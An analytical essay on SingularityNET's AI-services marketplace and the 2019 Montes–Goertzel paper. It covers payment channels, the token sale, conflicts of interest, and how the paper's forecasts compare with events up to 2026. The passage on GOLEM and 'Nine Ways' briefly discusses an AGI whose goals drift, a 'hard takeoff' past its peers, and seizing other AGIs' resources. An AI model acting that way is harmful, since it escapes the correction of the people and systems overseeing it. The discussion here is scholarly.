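# SingularityNET and the Montes–Goertzel paper on decentralized AI

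## What is SingularityNET, and how are Montes and Goertzel tied to it?

SingularityNET is an online marketplace where developers sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) programs and customers pay in a cryptocurrency. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel launched it in 2017 with several partners and leads the SingularityNET Foundation, which builds and manages the network. Goertzel hopes that AI programs trading with one another will eventually combine to form artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most tasks people can. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Gabriel Axel Montes argued for such a marketplace in "Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence", a five-page article in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, using SingularityNET as their case study.

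A blockchain, or distributed ledger, is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, with no single owner. SingularityNET began on the Ethereum blockchain. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically, such as by releasing a payment when certain conditions are met. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for letting AI programs do business through blockchains, describes such a contract as agreement, escrow agent and court in one, which suits software because a program cannot be sued. A token is a unit of cryptocurrency that a smart contract issues and tracks. SingularityNET's founders named their token AGI, which caused enough confusion that *An Overview of Blockchain Integration with Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) pointed out that the token was named after artificial general intelligence but was a different thing.

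"Decentralized" means spread over many parties. The term can apply to the computers that do the work, access to the market, or the power to make decisions, and a system can be decentralized in one of these ways and centralized in another.

### How a purchase works

Suppose a developer has a program that translates Russian into English and wants to charge, say, one token a page. The program stays on the developer's own server, and the developer installs the daemon beside it. The daemon is software that receives outside requests, checks the payment and passes each request on to the program. SingularityNET's notes for developers describe the daemon as an adapter, so the translation program needs no blockchain code.

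Next, the developer adds the service to the registry, a smart contract that lists the available services. The entry is on the blockchain, while details such as the server's address are in IPFS, a file-sharing network, according to SingularityNET's documentation wiki. Customers can browse the services in a web app or, according to SingularityNET's contract repository, search the registry by organization, service name or tag.

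A second smart contract, the multi-party escrow, handles payment. The customer deposits 100 tokens there, then uses 50 of them to open a payment channel to the developer, with an expiry date. The customer can withdraw the other 50 at any time but cannot take back the 50 in the channel until the channel expires.

With each page, the customer sends a digitally signed message that lets the developer collect a cumulative total from the channel. The total is one token for the first page, rises to two with the second, and so on. Before passing the page to the translation program, the daemon checks that the signature is genuine, the new total equals the old total plus the price, the channel holds enough to cover it, and the channel won't expire too soon. All of this happens off the blockchain. To collect the money, the developer sends the latest signed message to the escrow contract, which pays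 out that total.

| Event | Total the customer has signed for | Channel balance on the blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Channel opens | 0 | 50 |
| First page | 1 | 50 |
| Second page | 2 | 50 |
| Thirtieth page | 30 | 50 |
| Developer claims payment | Count restarts at 0 | 20 |

Each time the developer claims payment, the contract also increases the channel's counter. This invalidates the old signatures, so the developer cannot cash the same message twice. The customer can add funds and extend the expiry date, or wait for the channel to expire and collect what is left.

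Thirty translations therefore take about three blockchain transactions (the deposit, the opening of the channel and the claim) instead of thirty. *Payment Channel (aka., State Channel)*, an explainer from the Australian science agency CSIRO, compares this with a monthly electricity bill, where one payment covers the whole month's use. Without some form of bundling, a market in one-token jobs would hardly work on Ethereum, where every transaction carries a fee and takes time to confirm.

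The customer signs for each page before seeing the translation, and SingularityNET's escrow doesn't check the work before paying. The escrow assures the developer that the money exists, and it limits a cheated customer's loss to the price of one page, since someone who gets back gibberish can stop signing. *The Agent Economy* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the hired program submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the job and the contract checks the proof before paying. SingularityNET looked to reputation to establish whether a translation is any good. An early guide on HackerNoon describes a scheme in which buyers and sellers score each other between zero and one after a transaction, and sellers whose scores fall too low lose some of the tokens they have put up as a deposit.

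The blockchain doesn't do the translating either. In *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, the finance researcher Mafrur (2025) notes that SingularityNET's AI models run off the blockchain, which is used to find services, make payments and track reputation. The list of services and the payment records are decentralized in that many computers keep them. Market access is meant to be decentralized too, since the project presents itself as open to any developer. But the computing in this example happens on one server controlled by one developer, and if the developer switches it off, the service stops even if the registry still lists it.

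### When one AI service hires another

As described so far, SingularityNET resembles an app store with unusual infrastructure, but Goertzel's larger idea is that the services can also buy from one another. In an example that Unlock Blockchain quotes, a user asks the network to summarize a document, receives bids from twenty summarizing services and picks one on price and reputation. The chosen service cannot handle a video embedded in the document, so it pays part of its fee to a video-summarizing service. It pays another part to a translation service for a quotation in Russian.

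With illustrative prices, the user might pay ten tokens for the summary, of which the summarizing service passes three to the video service and one to the translator, keeping six. The payments work as before. A channel runs one way, from one payer to one payee, so the summarizing service needs a channel of its own to each service that it hires, and in those channels it stands in the customer's position. The user deals only with the summarizing service and may never learn that the others took part. (The bidding is an extra layer. The registry contract offers a search, not an auction.)

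The project's 2017 white paper, which set out its design and plans, made this subcontracting a selling point. It promised that AI services could "exchange work and subcontract with a high degree of flexibility", as quoted in Bitcoin Magazine. Goertzel had far bigger hopes for it. In an interview reported by The Sociable (2019), he described the cooperating services as a kind of "society of minds", more intelligent together than any one of them alone. The same article says that the blockchain foundation was not yet seen as crucial but would become so once more powerful AI emerged. A company could run a translation market on an ordinary database, and the case for the blockchain rests mostly on who should control the AI that the project expects to come later.

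### The founders and the 2017 token sale

Goertzel told the interviewer that he had thought of an AI marketplace in the 1990s, when the technology could not yet support one. The project took shape in 2017 around Hanson Robotics, the maker of the humanoid robot Sophia. Goertzel was chief scientist there. Lee, in *This company wants to grow AI by using blockchain*, reports that Goertzel introduced SingularityNET as the next step from the firm's cloud software for robots. Motley (2017), in *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform*, names Goertzel and the roboticist David Hanson as its leaders, and the company calls Simone Giacomelli a co-founder in its press release. Sophia, whose title was "Chief Humanoid," announced the token sale at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon.

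The project raised its money through the sale of AGI tokens, which buyers could later spend on AI services and use to vote on the network's affairs. According to HackerNoon's guide, 500 million of the one billion tokens were for sale, 200 million were for a reward pool to be paid out over ten years, 180 million were for the founders, 80 million were for the Foundation and 45 million were for promotional rewards. Those figures add up to 1,005 million, so at least one is slightly off. At the public price of ten cents reported in CryptoSlate's *A Glimpse Into SingularityNET*, the founders' share was worth about 18 million dollars on paper.

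SingularityNET raised 36 million dollars in a two-day token sale in December 2017. According to an email from the company to its supporters, reposted as *Singularity TGE Sells Out In 66 secs*, the first round opened on 21 December with a limit of five ether (Ethereum's own currency) per person, and thousands of people bought tokens over 24 hours. The company lifted the limit the next day, and the remaining tokens sold in 66 seconds. The usual account, that the company raised the full 36 million dollars in a minute, comes from its press release of 22 December, which FinSMEs (2017) printed in full and which puts the time at under 60 seconds.

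The press release is also the best source for the claim that demand far exceeded supply. According to the release, more than 20,000 people registered to buy $361 million worth of tokens, ten times the company's $36 million limit, and identity checks then cut the pool to 5,000. Trade sites repeated the figures, and Unlock Blockchain attributed them to the company. The figures measure what people said they wanted before the sale. Nobody had to pay to register, and because the sale was heavily publicized and had a fixed limit, people had reason to ask for more than they expected to get.

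### From the alpha version to the beta launch

After raising the money, the team released an alpha version, a test network on which users could call a few AI services. The white paper had promised a fuller beta version for July 2018, but that date slipped, and Invest in Blockchain quotes Goertzel admitting that naming it had been "a bit too enthusiastic". A revised plan in June 2018 assigned more than 50 of the project's own researchers to put the first services on the network, so SingularityNET itself was to supply many of the early services.

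SingularityNET changed its payment system during development. A copy of its daemon documentation describes an early design in which the customer had to create and fund a "job" contract before calling a service. By the release dated 4 December 2018, SingularityNET's *snet-daemon* (2018) worked with the multi-party escrow and its channels. The Cryptonomist reported that early the next year the team opened the beta for private testing on Ropsten, an Ethereum test network, and planned public testing for 11 February. The project announced "AI is now decentralized!" on Twitter when the beta went live on Ethereum's main network on 28 February 2019, seven months late.

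The article is in a 2019 volume of the journal, but its DOI, listed with the abstract on the University of Newcastle's page *Mr Gabriel Axel Montes*, is dated November 2018. Montes and Goertzel evidently wrote it before the marketplace opened on Ethereum, when the platform in their case study was still in testing.

### From AGI to AGIX

The token kept the name AGI for a little over two more years. On 28 May 2021 the project recorded every holder's balance and began replacing AGI tokens one for one with a new token, AGIX, a process it planned to finish on 31 May. SingularityNET said in its announcement that it wanted to expand to another blockchain, Cardano, and issue a second billion tokens there over 91 years, at a steadily falling rate. The old contract had a built-in limit of one billion tokens, so the project needed a new contract. The old name's likeness to "artificial general intelligence"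 had nothing to do with the change. According to the announcement, an overwhelming majority of the community had voted for the plan that February. But the plan ended a limit that early buyers had reason to think was permanent, since CryptoSlate had reported in 2018 that there would only ever be one billion tokens.

As with its predecessor, holders could use AGIX to pay for AI services and vote on the network's affairs. According to Binance, they could also stake it, locking tokens up for 30 days at a time in return for rewards. In 2024 the project agreed to merge AGIX with the tokens of two other blockchain AI ventures, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol.

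### The two authors

Goertzel was writing about his own venture. He was SingularityNET's chief executive when the article appeared, and the abstract describes the project as "being developed by Ben Goertzel and colleagues". The company told token buyers by email that the platform was being built on OpenCog, the open-source AGI software that Goertzel had started in 2008. Goertzel's website lists him as leader of both the SingularityNET Foundation and the OpenCog Foundation, and as chief scientist of several companies in what the site calls the SingularityNET ecosystem.

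Montes's connection to SingularityNET is less clear. His University of Newcastle profile describes him as a doctoral student in Australia studying the sense of agency in stroke patients, and as the founder of a company called Neural Axis. It lists another 2019 publication with Goertzel, a chapter on consciousness and AGI, but no position at SingularityNET. According to a later biography from the California Institute for Human Science, *Gabriel Axel Montes, Ph.D*, he worked with Goertzel on AGI "as early as 2017", and SingularityNET was among the firms where he led systems that turned ideas about cognition into AI products. Montes and Goertzel also co-wrote a book, *The Consciousness Explosion*, published in 2024.

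Montes was already collaborating with Goertzel when they wrote the article, and he worked at SingularityNET at some point. The institute gives neither a job title nor dates, and Mondo.NYC's speaker biography, *Gabriel Axel Montes*, says only that he had worked in emerging technologies, including blockchain, since 2017. It is unclear whether SingularityNET was paying him while he wrote about it.

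## What does the paper argue, and how closely does it follow the project's own case?

In *Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence*, Montes and Goertzel (2019) criticize the AI industry, propose a remedy, and draw two predictions from it. (This account rests on the article's abstract.) They argue that a few very large corporations dominate AI and look after their own stakeholders. Businesses everywhere need AI services, they say, but many lack the capital to develop them. They add that independent developers struggle to get noticed or paid, and that the field has no common standards to help AI programs work together.

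The paper's remedy is a market for AI services on a distributed ledger, with SingularityNET as the example. Montes and Goertzel predict that such a market will make AI development fairer. They also predict that it will let AI programs coordinate, and that this coordination will help produce an AGI that is highly capable and good for humanity.

A reader could agree that a few large firms have too much control over AI without accepting decentralization as the remedy. Governments could, for instance, break up the largest firms or pay for public computing centers.

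### The claims beside the white papers

SingularityNET had made nearly all of these points before the article appeared. This is unsurprising, since Goertzel co-wrote the article and is listed in the bibliography of Goertzel (2021), *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, as first of five authors of the project's 2017 white paper and sole author of the 2019 version. The wording is also close. The 2017 white paper's title refers to a "decentralized, open market" for AIs, and the article proposes a "distributed, decentralized, and democratized market" for them.

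Before the token sale, Bitcoin Magazine's *Creating a Blockchain-Based Network of Interoperable Artificial Intelligences* reported that the project wanted everyone to share the benefits of AI, not just a small set of powerful institutions. SingularityNET (2019) repeated this almost word for word in its second white paper. The project also shared the paper's claim that an oligopoly controls AI, complaining in its white paper that a few large companies keep the means of developing AI to themselves. According to CardanoCube's profile of the project, *About SingularityNET*, a handful of corporations control most AI research. The companies the paper criticizes were also the project's competitors, as Goertzel told Bitcoin Magazine in 2017, "We'll be competing with Google and Facebook".

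In a later newspaper column, *The crusade against the oligopolies*, Goertzel offers an explanation of how such dominance arises, borrowed from Per Molander's book *The Anatomy of Inequality*. In this explanation, people bet against one another repeatedly, and some of the best bets are risky. Someone with large savings can take those bets and survive a loss, while someone without savings has to pass them up. A small lead, even one due to luck, therefore brings better returns and keeps growing until one player owns nearly everything. This may help explain why rich firms can afford speculative AI research and hire so many of the people with doctorates in the field.

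But the same reasoning applies to a token-based marketplace. Goertzel himself complains in the column that a few cryptocurrencies have captured most of the blockchain world's market value. Keeping the payment records on many computers doesn't stop a rich seller from buying better hardware and undercutting the rest. Goertzel proposes changing the rules by inventing new kinds of money and new forms of cooperation, but he doesn't say which rules would stop a leading seller from getting further ahead.

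The other three complaints match features of the product. For businesses without capital, the 2017 draft white paper promised AI services to any customer through easily accessible interfaces. For developers, the project offered an easy way to earn money from their programs. Otherwise, according to CardanoCube, independent developers usually earn the most by selling their programs to a big technology company, which concentrates control further. Bitcoin Magazine reported in 2017 that the startup was already developing standards, the lack of which was the third complaint.

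Every problem the paper diagnoses is one that SingularityNET proposed to solve. Founders often build products for problems they have noticed, so this match isn't suspicious in itself, but it may have narrowed the diagnosis. The abstract doesn't mention data or computing power, two advantages of large firms that a marketplace for finished services does little to offset.

The article differs from the publicity most in being more confident. According to the draft white paper, a blockchain framework for AI programs "can enable the emergence of a collective intelligence". Montes and Goertzel write that decentralized AI *will* create the infrastructure for coordination, and that this *will* significantly help AI evolve into AGI. Goertzel had also told Bitcoin Magazine that the platform would not remove the need for basic research on reasoning, learning and memory. An abstract leaves little room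 for qualifications, but it is still odd that the material published before a token sale was more cautious.

The AGI forecast in the abstract has no date and no test that would count against it. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the term "deep hype" for promises like this, which are set so far in an undefined future that hardly anyone can check them now, yet keep attracting attention and investment. The term fits the AGI forecast better than the fairness forecast, because anyone with access to the payment records could check whether small developers are earning money.

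### A case study of an unfinished marketplace

The abstract calls SingularityNET a "watershed project" and names Goertzel, one of the paper's authors, among its developers. People can usually recognize a turning point only afterwards, but the abstract was public twelve weeks before the project's beta opened. Lifeboat Foundation reproduced it on 7 December 2018 in a blog post, *Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence*.

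A case study at that stage could still explain how the contracts and payments fit together and show that they could work on a test network. It could also compare the planned rules with those of a corporate platform, for instance on who may list or remove a service.

It could not show that the market made AI development fairer. That would require knowing what developers earned before and after they joined, and how they fared against similar developers who sold through a large cloud company. If five sellers took 90% of the income, the network would have reproduced the problem Montes and Goertzel complain about. The AGI forecast would need different evidence, such as a group of cooperating services that beat the best single program on tasks they weren't built for.

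Montes and Goertzel say they describe the "features and ethical advantages" of the system. The design is enough to establish the features, but the advantages depend on how people use the system.

### What wider use would do for the token

Anyone who wants to buy a service on SingularityNET must first obtain its tokens. Elmandjra, in a student paper at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the general pattern in crypto networks, in which independent providers supply a service in return for a token that the software keeps scarce. More use should then increase demand for the limited supply of tokens.

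A rough calculation gives an idea of the effect. Let S be the value in dollars of all payments in a year, M the number of tokens, and V the number of times that an average token changes hands in the year. The tokens just cover the payments when

price of a token = S ÷ (M × V)

If payments come to $50 million a year and each of the original one billion tokens changes hands five times a year, the price of a token is one cent. If payments double, the price rises to two cents, and the value of the 180 million tokens set aside for the founders rises from $1.8 million to $3.6 million. But if sellers then cash in their tokens faster, so that each one changes hands ten times a year, the price drops back to one cent. Speculators can also push the real price far above or below this figure.

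The payments in S include those between AI programs. In the earlier example, a user paid ten tokens for a summary, and the summarizing service spent four of them on a video service and a translator, so one sale led to payments totaling fourteen tokens. The summarizing service also had to lock up tokens in its payment channels before it could use other services, which kept those tokens out of circulation. Montes and Goertzel expect coordination between AI programs to help bring about AGI, and on SingularityNET that coordination would also add to the demand for tokens.

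The founders therefore stood to gain if the article drew developers, customers or token buyers to the network. Goertzel told Bitcoin Magazine that the system would become "a large and lucrative business", although he described his and Hanson's deepest motives as transhumanist, meaning that they hoped to transform the human condition through technology. Their financial interest means that the article's praise for SingularityNET counts for less than the same praise would from a customer or an outside researcher, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

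### From narrow AI to AGI

Goertzel's premise is that AI programs are powerful but narrow. In Verdict AI's *Hanson Robotics bringing AI development to the masses*, he cites one AI that plays Go, one that drives a car and one that checks for credit card fraud, and proposes to bring such programs together.

The programs first need a common language for describing what they do. In 2020 Goertzel and his colleague Nil Geisweiller proposed one called AI-DSL, which would also let the programs arrange deals without human help. The programs could then hire and pay one another. Giacomelli, the co-founder, told The Innovator (2017) that this would create a self-organizing economy. If customers reward the combinations that work well, the network should handle a growing range of tasks, and Goertzel hopes that general intelligence will eventually emerge from this "society of minds".

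Goertzel doesn't expect ordinary commercial programs to manage this alone. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* he writes that the first human-level AGI will probably combine components from practical AI with others designed for general intelligence. His candidate for the second kind is Hyperon, a redesign of OpenCog. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) covers the system's integration with SingularityNET's infrastructure. Hyperon keeps its knowledge in a store called the Atomspace, and Goertzel wants such stores to span several networks with different owners. SingularityNET is therefore both a marketplace for other people's software and the planned platform for Goertzel's own research program.

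Division of labor falls far short of general intelligence. The summarizing service can pass on a video because somebody built it to recognize videos and look for another service to handle them. A market can reward that arrangement once it exists, but a general intelligence would have to break up tasks nobody had foreseen and learn from the results. If one program, perhaps Hyperon, acquires that ability, most of the network's intelligence will be in that program, and whoever runs it will have a great deal of power over the rest of the network.

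Spreading Hyperon's knowledge among many owners would reduce this danger. But Goertzel concedes that it is easy to declare a commitment to decentralization and much harder to design an AGI around it.

### Would shared control give an AGI good goals?

Even if the network does produce AGI, Montes and Goertzel need a further premise to conclude that the AGI will be beneficial, because wide ownership does not by itself make a system's goals good. Google's parent company has many shareholders, and the article's complaint about large AI firms is that they serve their stakeholders. Token holders are stakeholders too. Built on Cardano's *SingularityNET*, another profile of the project, describes a plan for them to make most major governance decisions in the network's early phases, and they might vote for whatever raises the token's price. Even owners with better intentions could disagree about what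 is good, or agree and then fail to build a system that does it.

Goertzel's best reply is in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*. He thinks ethical maturity develops in stages, in machines as in people. A mind begins with erratic empathy, learns conventional rules, works out its own principles and may eventually be able to examine and revise its deepest beliefs. An AI that must pursue a company's or an army's goals without question is unlikely to get that far, and Goertzel sums up the work of the best-funded AI teams as "selling, killing, spying and gambling". He also doesn't think publishing the code is enough, since a company can run open code on private data and keep control of the resulting system. He writes that SingularityNET rests on the "hypothesis" that a democratic, decentralized basis is more likely to produce AI that is flexible and reflective enough for advanced ethics.

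This is a better argument than an appeal to shared ownership alone, because it identifies something that centralized control might damage. But a marketplace also rewards programs for serving whoever pays. A translation service that questioned its customers' purposes would probably lose them to one that just translated, and selling is on Goertzel's own list. The 2019 white paper addresses this problem with the goal of a network that rewards "beneficial players", which leaves open who decides what is beneficial.

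An AI that can revise its deepest beliefs might also revise its concern for people. To address this problem, Goertzel proposed a design called GOLEM, which is supposed to keep an AGI's initial goals in place while it makes itself more intelligent. By his account, a version with certain parts permanently fixed would be easier to prove safe, but a version that could change everything would learn better and might be ethically preferable. The reflective AI that he hopes decentralization will produce looks more like the second version.

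Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, had already considered whether a group of AGIs could correct a member that went wrong. They thought it could if the AGIs were about equally powerful and had roughly similar ethics. The group would not protect against a "hard takeoff", in which one AGI rapidly becomes far more intelligent than the rest as its principles change, although Goertzel and Pitt thought the others might still defend themselves if that AGI could not easily seize their resources. A market open to any developer has no obvious way to ensure that its members have similar ethics.

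Goertzel has since conceded more broadly that decentralization is "not intrinsically a good thing" and can work better or worse than centralization, depending on many factors. He wrote this in his newspaper column while SingularityNET was moving most of its technology to the Cardano blockchain. He added that economic models for tokens rarely work out as expected once real people and businesses are involved.

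### How much of the belief is older than the token?

*Nine Ways* came out five years before the token sale, so it is good evidence of what Goertzel thought before he had a token to sell. He and Pitt were skeptical of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone. They doubted that a closed group could keep AGI safe, since outsiders might seize it or a member might defect. They thought that more people could find the flaws if development were open. They also admitted that their preference for openness was an intuition, that terrorists might copy the code, and that neither approach was a panacea. *Nine Ways* mentions Bitcoin as an example of a network that stays healthy as long as most of its members behave as its designers intended, not as a way to pay for AI.

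Goertzel makes a similar case on his website's page about free and open AI, where he recommends OpenCog and several other open-source projects. He also warns that OpenAI, then new to the field, had made no long-term commitment to openness.

In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel traces the political idea back to 1995, when he recalls announcing on a web page that he would one day run for US president as a "decentralizationist". He also recalls wanting to keep early AGI away from centralized organizations with narrow goals while he was working on Webmind, a late-1990s project to run AI agents across the internet. He wrote these recollections while leading SingularityNET, so they are weaker evidence than the 2012 article. He says he gave decentralized money only brief thought in those years, because he expected it to take too long to compete with Visa and Mastercard.

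Belsunces Gonçalves describes the ideology behind much of the enthusiasm for AGI as cyberlibertarian, meaning that its adherents trust technology and free markets to make people free and see democratic government as an obstacle. Goertzel fits this description only in part. He and Pitt argued that a government ban on AGI research would probably fail and could make matters worse, but he also wants a vast number of people to control AGI democratically, through a network instead of a state.

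Goertzel's distrust of concentrated power, his preference for open development and his interest in communities of AGIs were all in print by 2012, so the token cannot have caused them. The 2019 article also makes economic claims: that small businesses need AI services, that developers need income and that a market on a blockchain can supply both. Demand for the token depends on these claims. Apart from Goertzel's recollection that he thought of an AI marketplace in the 1990s, the evidence for them starts with the project's own publicity.

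### Goertzel on mixed motives

In September 2026 Goertzel wrote about the same mixture of conviction and self-interest in other people. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay calling on the leading firms to slow down the improvement of their models. Gulf News reported in *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* that two of Amodei's best-known rivals supported the call. Two days after the essay, Goertzel (2026) responded in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that sincere worry was mixed with "crass self-interest" and a kind of elitism, and that this mixture ran through Amodei and "to an extent through me and you".

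Goertzel's explanation is partly evolutionary. Natural selection gave people drives that serve themselves and drives that serve their group, and life in a large society makes it hard to satisfy both. To avoid the discomfort, people tell themselves that they are managing the conflict better than they are. So they explain their own behavior in ways they need to believe, which may not be accurate. He adds that grandiosity and self-protection have overtaken him more than once.

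This remark is about human nature and is not an admission about SingularityNET. But if people understand their own motives as poorly as Goertzel thinks, his 2017 statement that the deepest reasons for the project were transhumanist cannot settle how much the prospect of a lucrative business mattered to him.

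## Have the paper's forecasts come true?

In the paper's abstract, published eight years ago, Montes and Goertzel predicted that a decentralized market would make AI development fairer. Enough time has passed to compare that prediction with events. If they were right, independent developers should by now be earning significant income on SingularityNET, and its customers should include businesses that could not have built AI themselves. If hardly anyone buys there, or the sellers are mostly the project's own companies, the prediction has so far failed for the market they chose as their example.

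### Did buyers and sellers come?

The most useful outside assessment is Mafrur's April 2025 review of AI tokens. It compares ten tokens by which blockchain each one uses, where the AI computing happens, what holders can do with the token and how the project makes money. Nine of the ten projects, including SingularityNET, do all or most of their computing off the blockchain. The exception, Cortex, runs AI models inside smart contracts and has few users.

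Mafrur also compared the token projects as a group with companies such as OpenAI and Amazon, and described their computing as "same architecture with trust layer shift". This means the AI still runs on someone's server, but the customer has to trust a different party.

The findings on SingularityNET itself are mostly unfavorable. Mafrur credits it and Ocean Protocol with "significant strides in infrastructure and vision" but describes their traction as limited and their transaction volumes as modest. Many of their offerings differ little from ordinary web services or from the AI models that developers publish, often for free, on the site Hugging Face.

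According to Mafrur, part of the trouble is that a market needs buyers and sellers at the same time. Developers hesitate to list services where there are few customers, and customers stay away until there is something worth buying. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already have customers and offer free tiers and business support. A newcomer to a token market has to set up a digital wallet and buy tokens before trying anything. Mafrur adds that blockchain services may cost considerably more because they have extra overhead and lack economies of scale.

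The review is more favorable elsewhere. Mafrur calls SingularityNET's adoption "gradual yet steadily expanding", with uses in medical research, translation, robotics and finance, and gives the project a central role in advancing blockchain-based AI marketplaces. The two notable examples are Rejuve, which studies aging, and NuNet, which works on decentralized computing. But *Decentralization Blueprint* (Rachmany, Ospina and colleagues, 2024) identifies both as SingularityNET spinoffs. That plan was written largely by members of the project's Supervisory Council, which token holders elect to advise on decentralization. The examples show that the project can start new ventures, but they are little evidence of whether outsiders find the marketplace worth using.

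Adoption could be both modest and growing, but Mafrur gives no figures for its level or growth. The review compares designs, often relying on the projects' own documents, and does not measure usage itself.

Mafrur also presents a founder's case for SingularityNET as research in its favor. Mafrur writes that "recent research" emphasizes the importance of breaking the AI oligopoly, and that a marketplace such as SingularityNET has the potential to democratize AI. The sentence cites a 2021 paper by Kumar and four colleagues on how an AI marketplace might work, and Montes and Goertzel's article, which was published six years before Mafrur's. Mafrur doesn't mention that Goertzel is a founder of the project, though a reader could find his name on both the article and the project's white paper in the reference list.

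Sales figures would be a better test of the forecasts than any review of designs, but public figures for the marketplace's usage or revenue are hard to find. Rachmany and colleagues write that the Foundation gives the community financial reports every year, sometimes late, and that the project has no unified method of reporting and analysis.

A patient researcher could still add up each seller's income from the escrow contract's records, but would have to watch for sellers who buy from themselves to inflate their sales and for test purchases by the project's staff.

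In the meantime, developers' behavior provides some evidence. SingularityNET launched a grant program called Deep Funding in mid-2022 and assigned it 30% of newly issued tokens. Grant winners don't have to use SingularityNET's tools, and Rachmany and colleagues report that many don't. Some never list anything on the marketplace. The council's plan describes the marketplace as difficult to use, with no formal help process and only a small central team to improve it. Developers usually take their projects elsewhere after delivering the funded work.

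These developers knew about the marketplace and had already received money from the project. If listing a service there had brought in customers, more of them would presumably have stayed. Rachmany and colleagues wanted to change how the project worked, which gave them a reason to dwell on its problems. But they were insiders, and one of the main authors came from the Foundation. Their account is from 2024, and the marketplace may have improved since.

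### Cheap AI without a token

Montes and Goertzel were right that a few companies would matter a great deal. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make the strongest AI models, and Mafrur finds that decentralized networks cannot match the computing power large firms use for training. Anthropic was founded after the article appeared, so newcomers can still join the leading group, but they need enormous capital.

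The leading AI companies can also decide who gets their best models. *Chat GPT-5.6 Launches Under Government Watch* (Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026 to only about 20 organizations. The US government had cleared each of them by name. Access therefore depended on a government as well as a corporation, and small businesses had no way to get it.

That restriction didn't last. About six weeks later, Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Competition Heats Up as OpenAI Gives More Users Access to GPT-5.6*, reported that OpenAI had broadened access to Sol, the flagship version. OpenAI also faced competition from open-weight models, which companies publish for others to run on their own computers. In July the Chinese firm Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which it described as the largest such model in the world (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Race Heats Up*). Few small firms own the hardware to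 run a model that large, but they can rent it, and they don't need OpenAI's approval or a special token.

Some of this AI is cheap or free. Jones writes that the GPT-5.6 family includes a low-cost version called Luna, and Mafrur notes that developers often publish leading AI models as open source.

Montes and Goertzel complained that many businesses lack the capital to develop AI services. Businesses can now rent these services cheaply instead, so this part of what Montes and Goertzel wanted has come much closer, through competition between large companies and the release of open-weight models. Low prices don't prove that small businesses use AI, let alone that they use it well.

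Independent developers may have benefited less. The developer in the earlier example charged one token, worth ten cents at the 2017 sale price, to translate a page of Russian. A general-purpose model may well do it for less. Developers can still earn a living by building products on someone else's model, but if the model comes from OpenAI or Google, they depend on the kind of company that Montes and Goertzel objected to. The fairness forecast therefore seems more accurate for people who buy AI than for the small developers who hoped to sell it.

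### Two models, one company

The paper's other forecast was that decentralized AI would help bring about AGI by letting AI programs coordinate. OpenAI has since provided an example of AI programs sharing difficult work. In September 2026, it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model produced the proof, and OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model it had released, to formalize and verify it. The two models split the work, much as Goertzel had hoped AI programs would, but both belonged to OpenAI.

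OpenAI could do this without a blockchain because it can assign tasks to its models directly, with no need for escrow contracts to guarantee payment between them. SingularityNET's registry, payment channels and reputation scores are for strangers who might cheat one another. A mathematical proof doesn't require private records, but such a market should have an advantage when the necessary skills or data belong to many owners, as with medical records that hospitals won't hand over to a technology company.

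The order of events also fits the forecast poorly. Goertzel wanted to start with narrow programs and reach general intelligence by having them work together. OpenAI first trained models that could each do many kinds of work, and later had two of them share the work on a proof. Specialist programs like those in the earlier example are less necessary when one model can summarize, translate and interpret video by itself.

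Cooperation might still prove essential to AGI. A fair test would give a single agent as much computing power as a whole group and see whether the group solved problems that the agent could not. If it did, that would support the claim that coordination helps. To support the case for decentralization, a decentralized group would also have to outperform one organized by a single company.

### Is GPT-6 Astra already an AGI?

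If AGI has already arrived, the paper's forecast about how it would arise is even more doubtful. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

The AGI Society responded on 10 September by comparing the evidence on Astra with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Goertzel chairs the society, a nonprofit that runs an annual research conference on AGI. He also leads a project to build AGI, and a finding that OpenAI had built it first would be bad news for that project.

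The society points out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. It does credit Astra with strong results, including on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments where an AI must work out the goal and the rules without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one step to the next. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

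Astra's other results are uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line tasks. The society's list of proposed tests also includes one from the critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who named ten varied tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities that researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence.

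These are reasonable grounds for caution, regardless of Goertzel's interest in the answer. The society also warns against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, since an ability spread over several AI systems may not belong to any one of them. That rule is sensible for judging claims about Astra, but SingularityNET forecasts that general intelligence will emerge from many systems working together. Anyone who would count a network of cooperating services as one AGI should also be willing to count OpenAI's models together, at least when they cooperate on the same task.

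Large companies have so far come closer to AGI than decentralized networks have. People disagree about whether Astra, which a large company built, qualifies as AGI, but no network of independently owned services has produced a comparable candidate. This doesn't refute Montes and Goertzel's forecast, which has no deadline. Their claim that an AGI from a decentralized network would be good for humanity can't be tested yet, because no such AGI exists.

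### The project's reply

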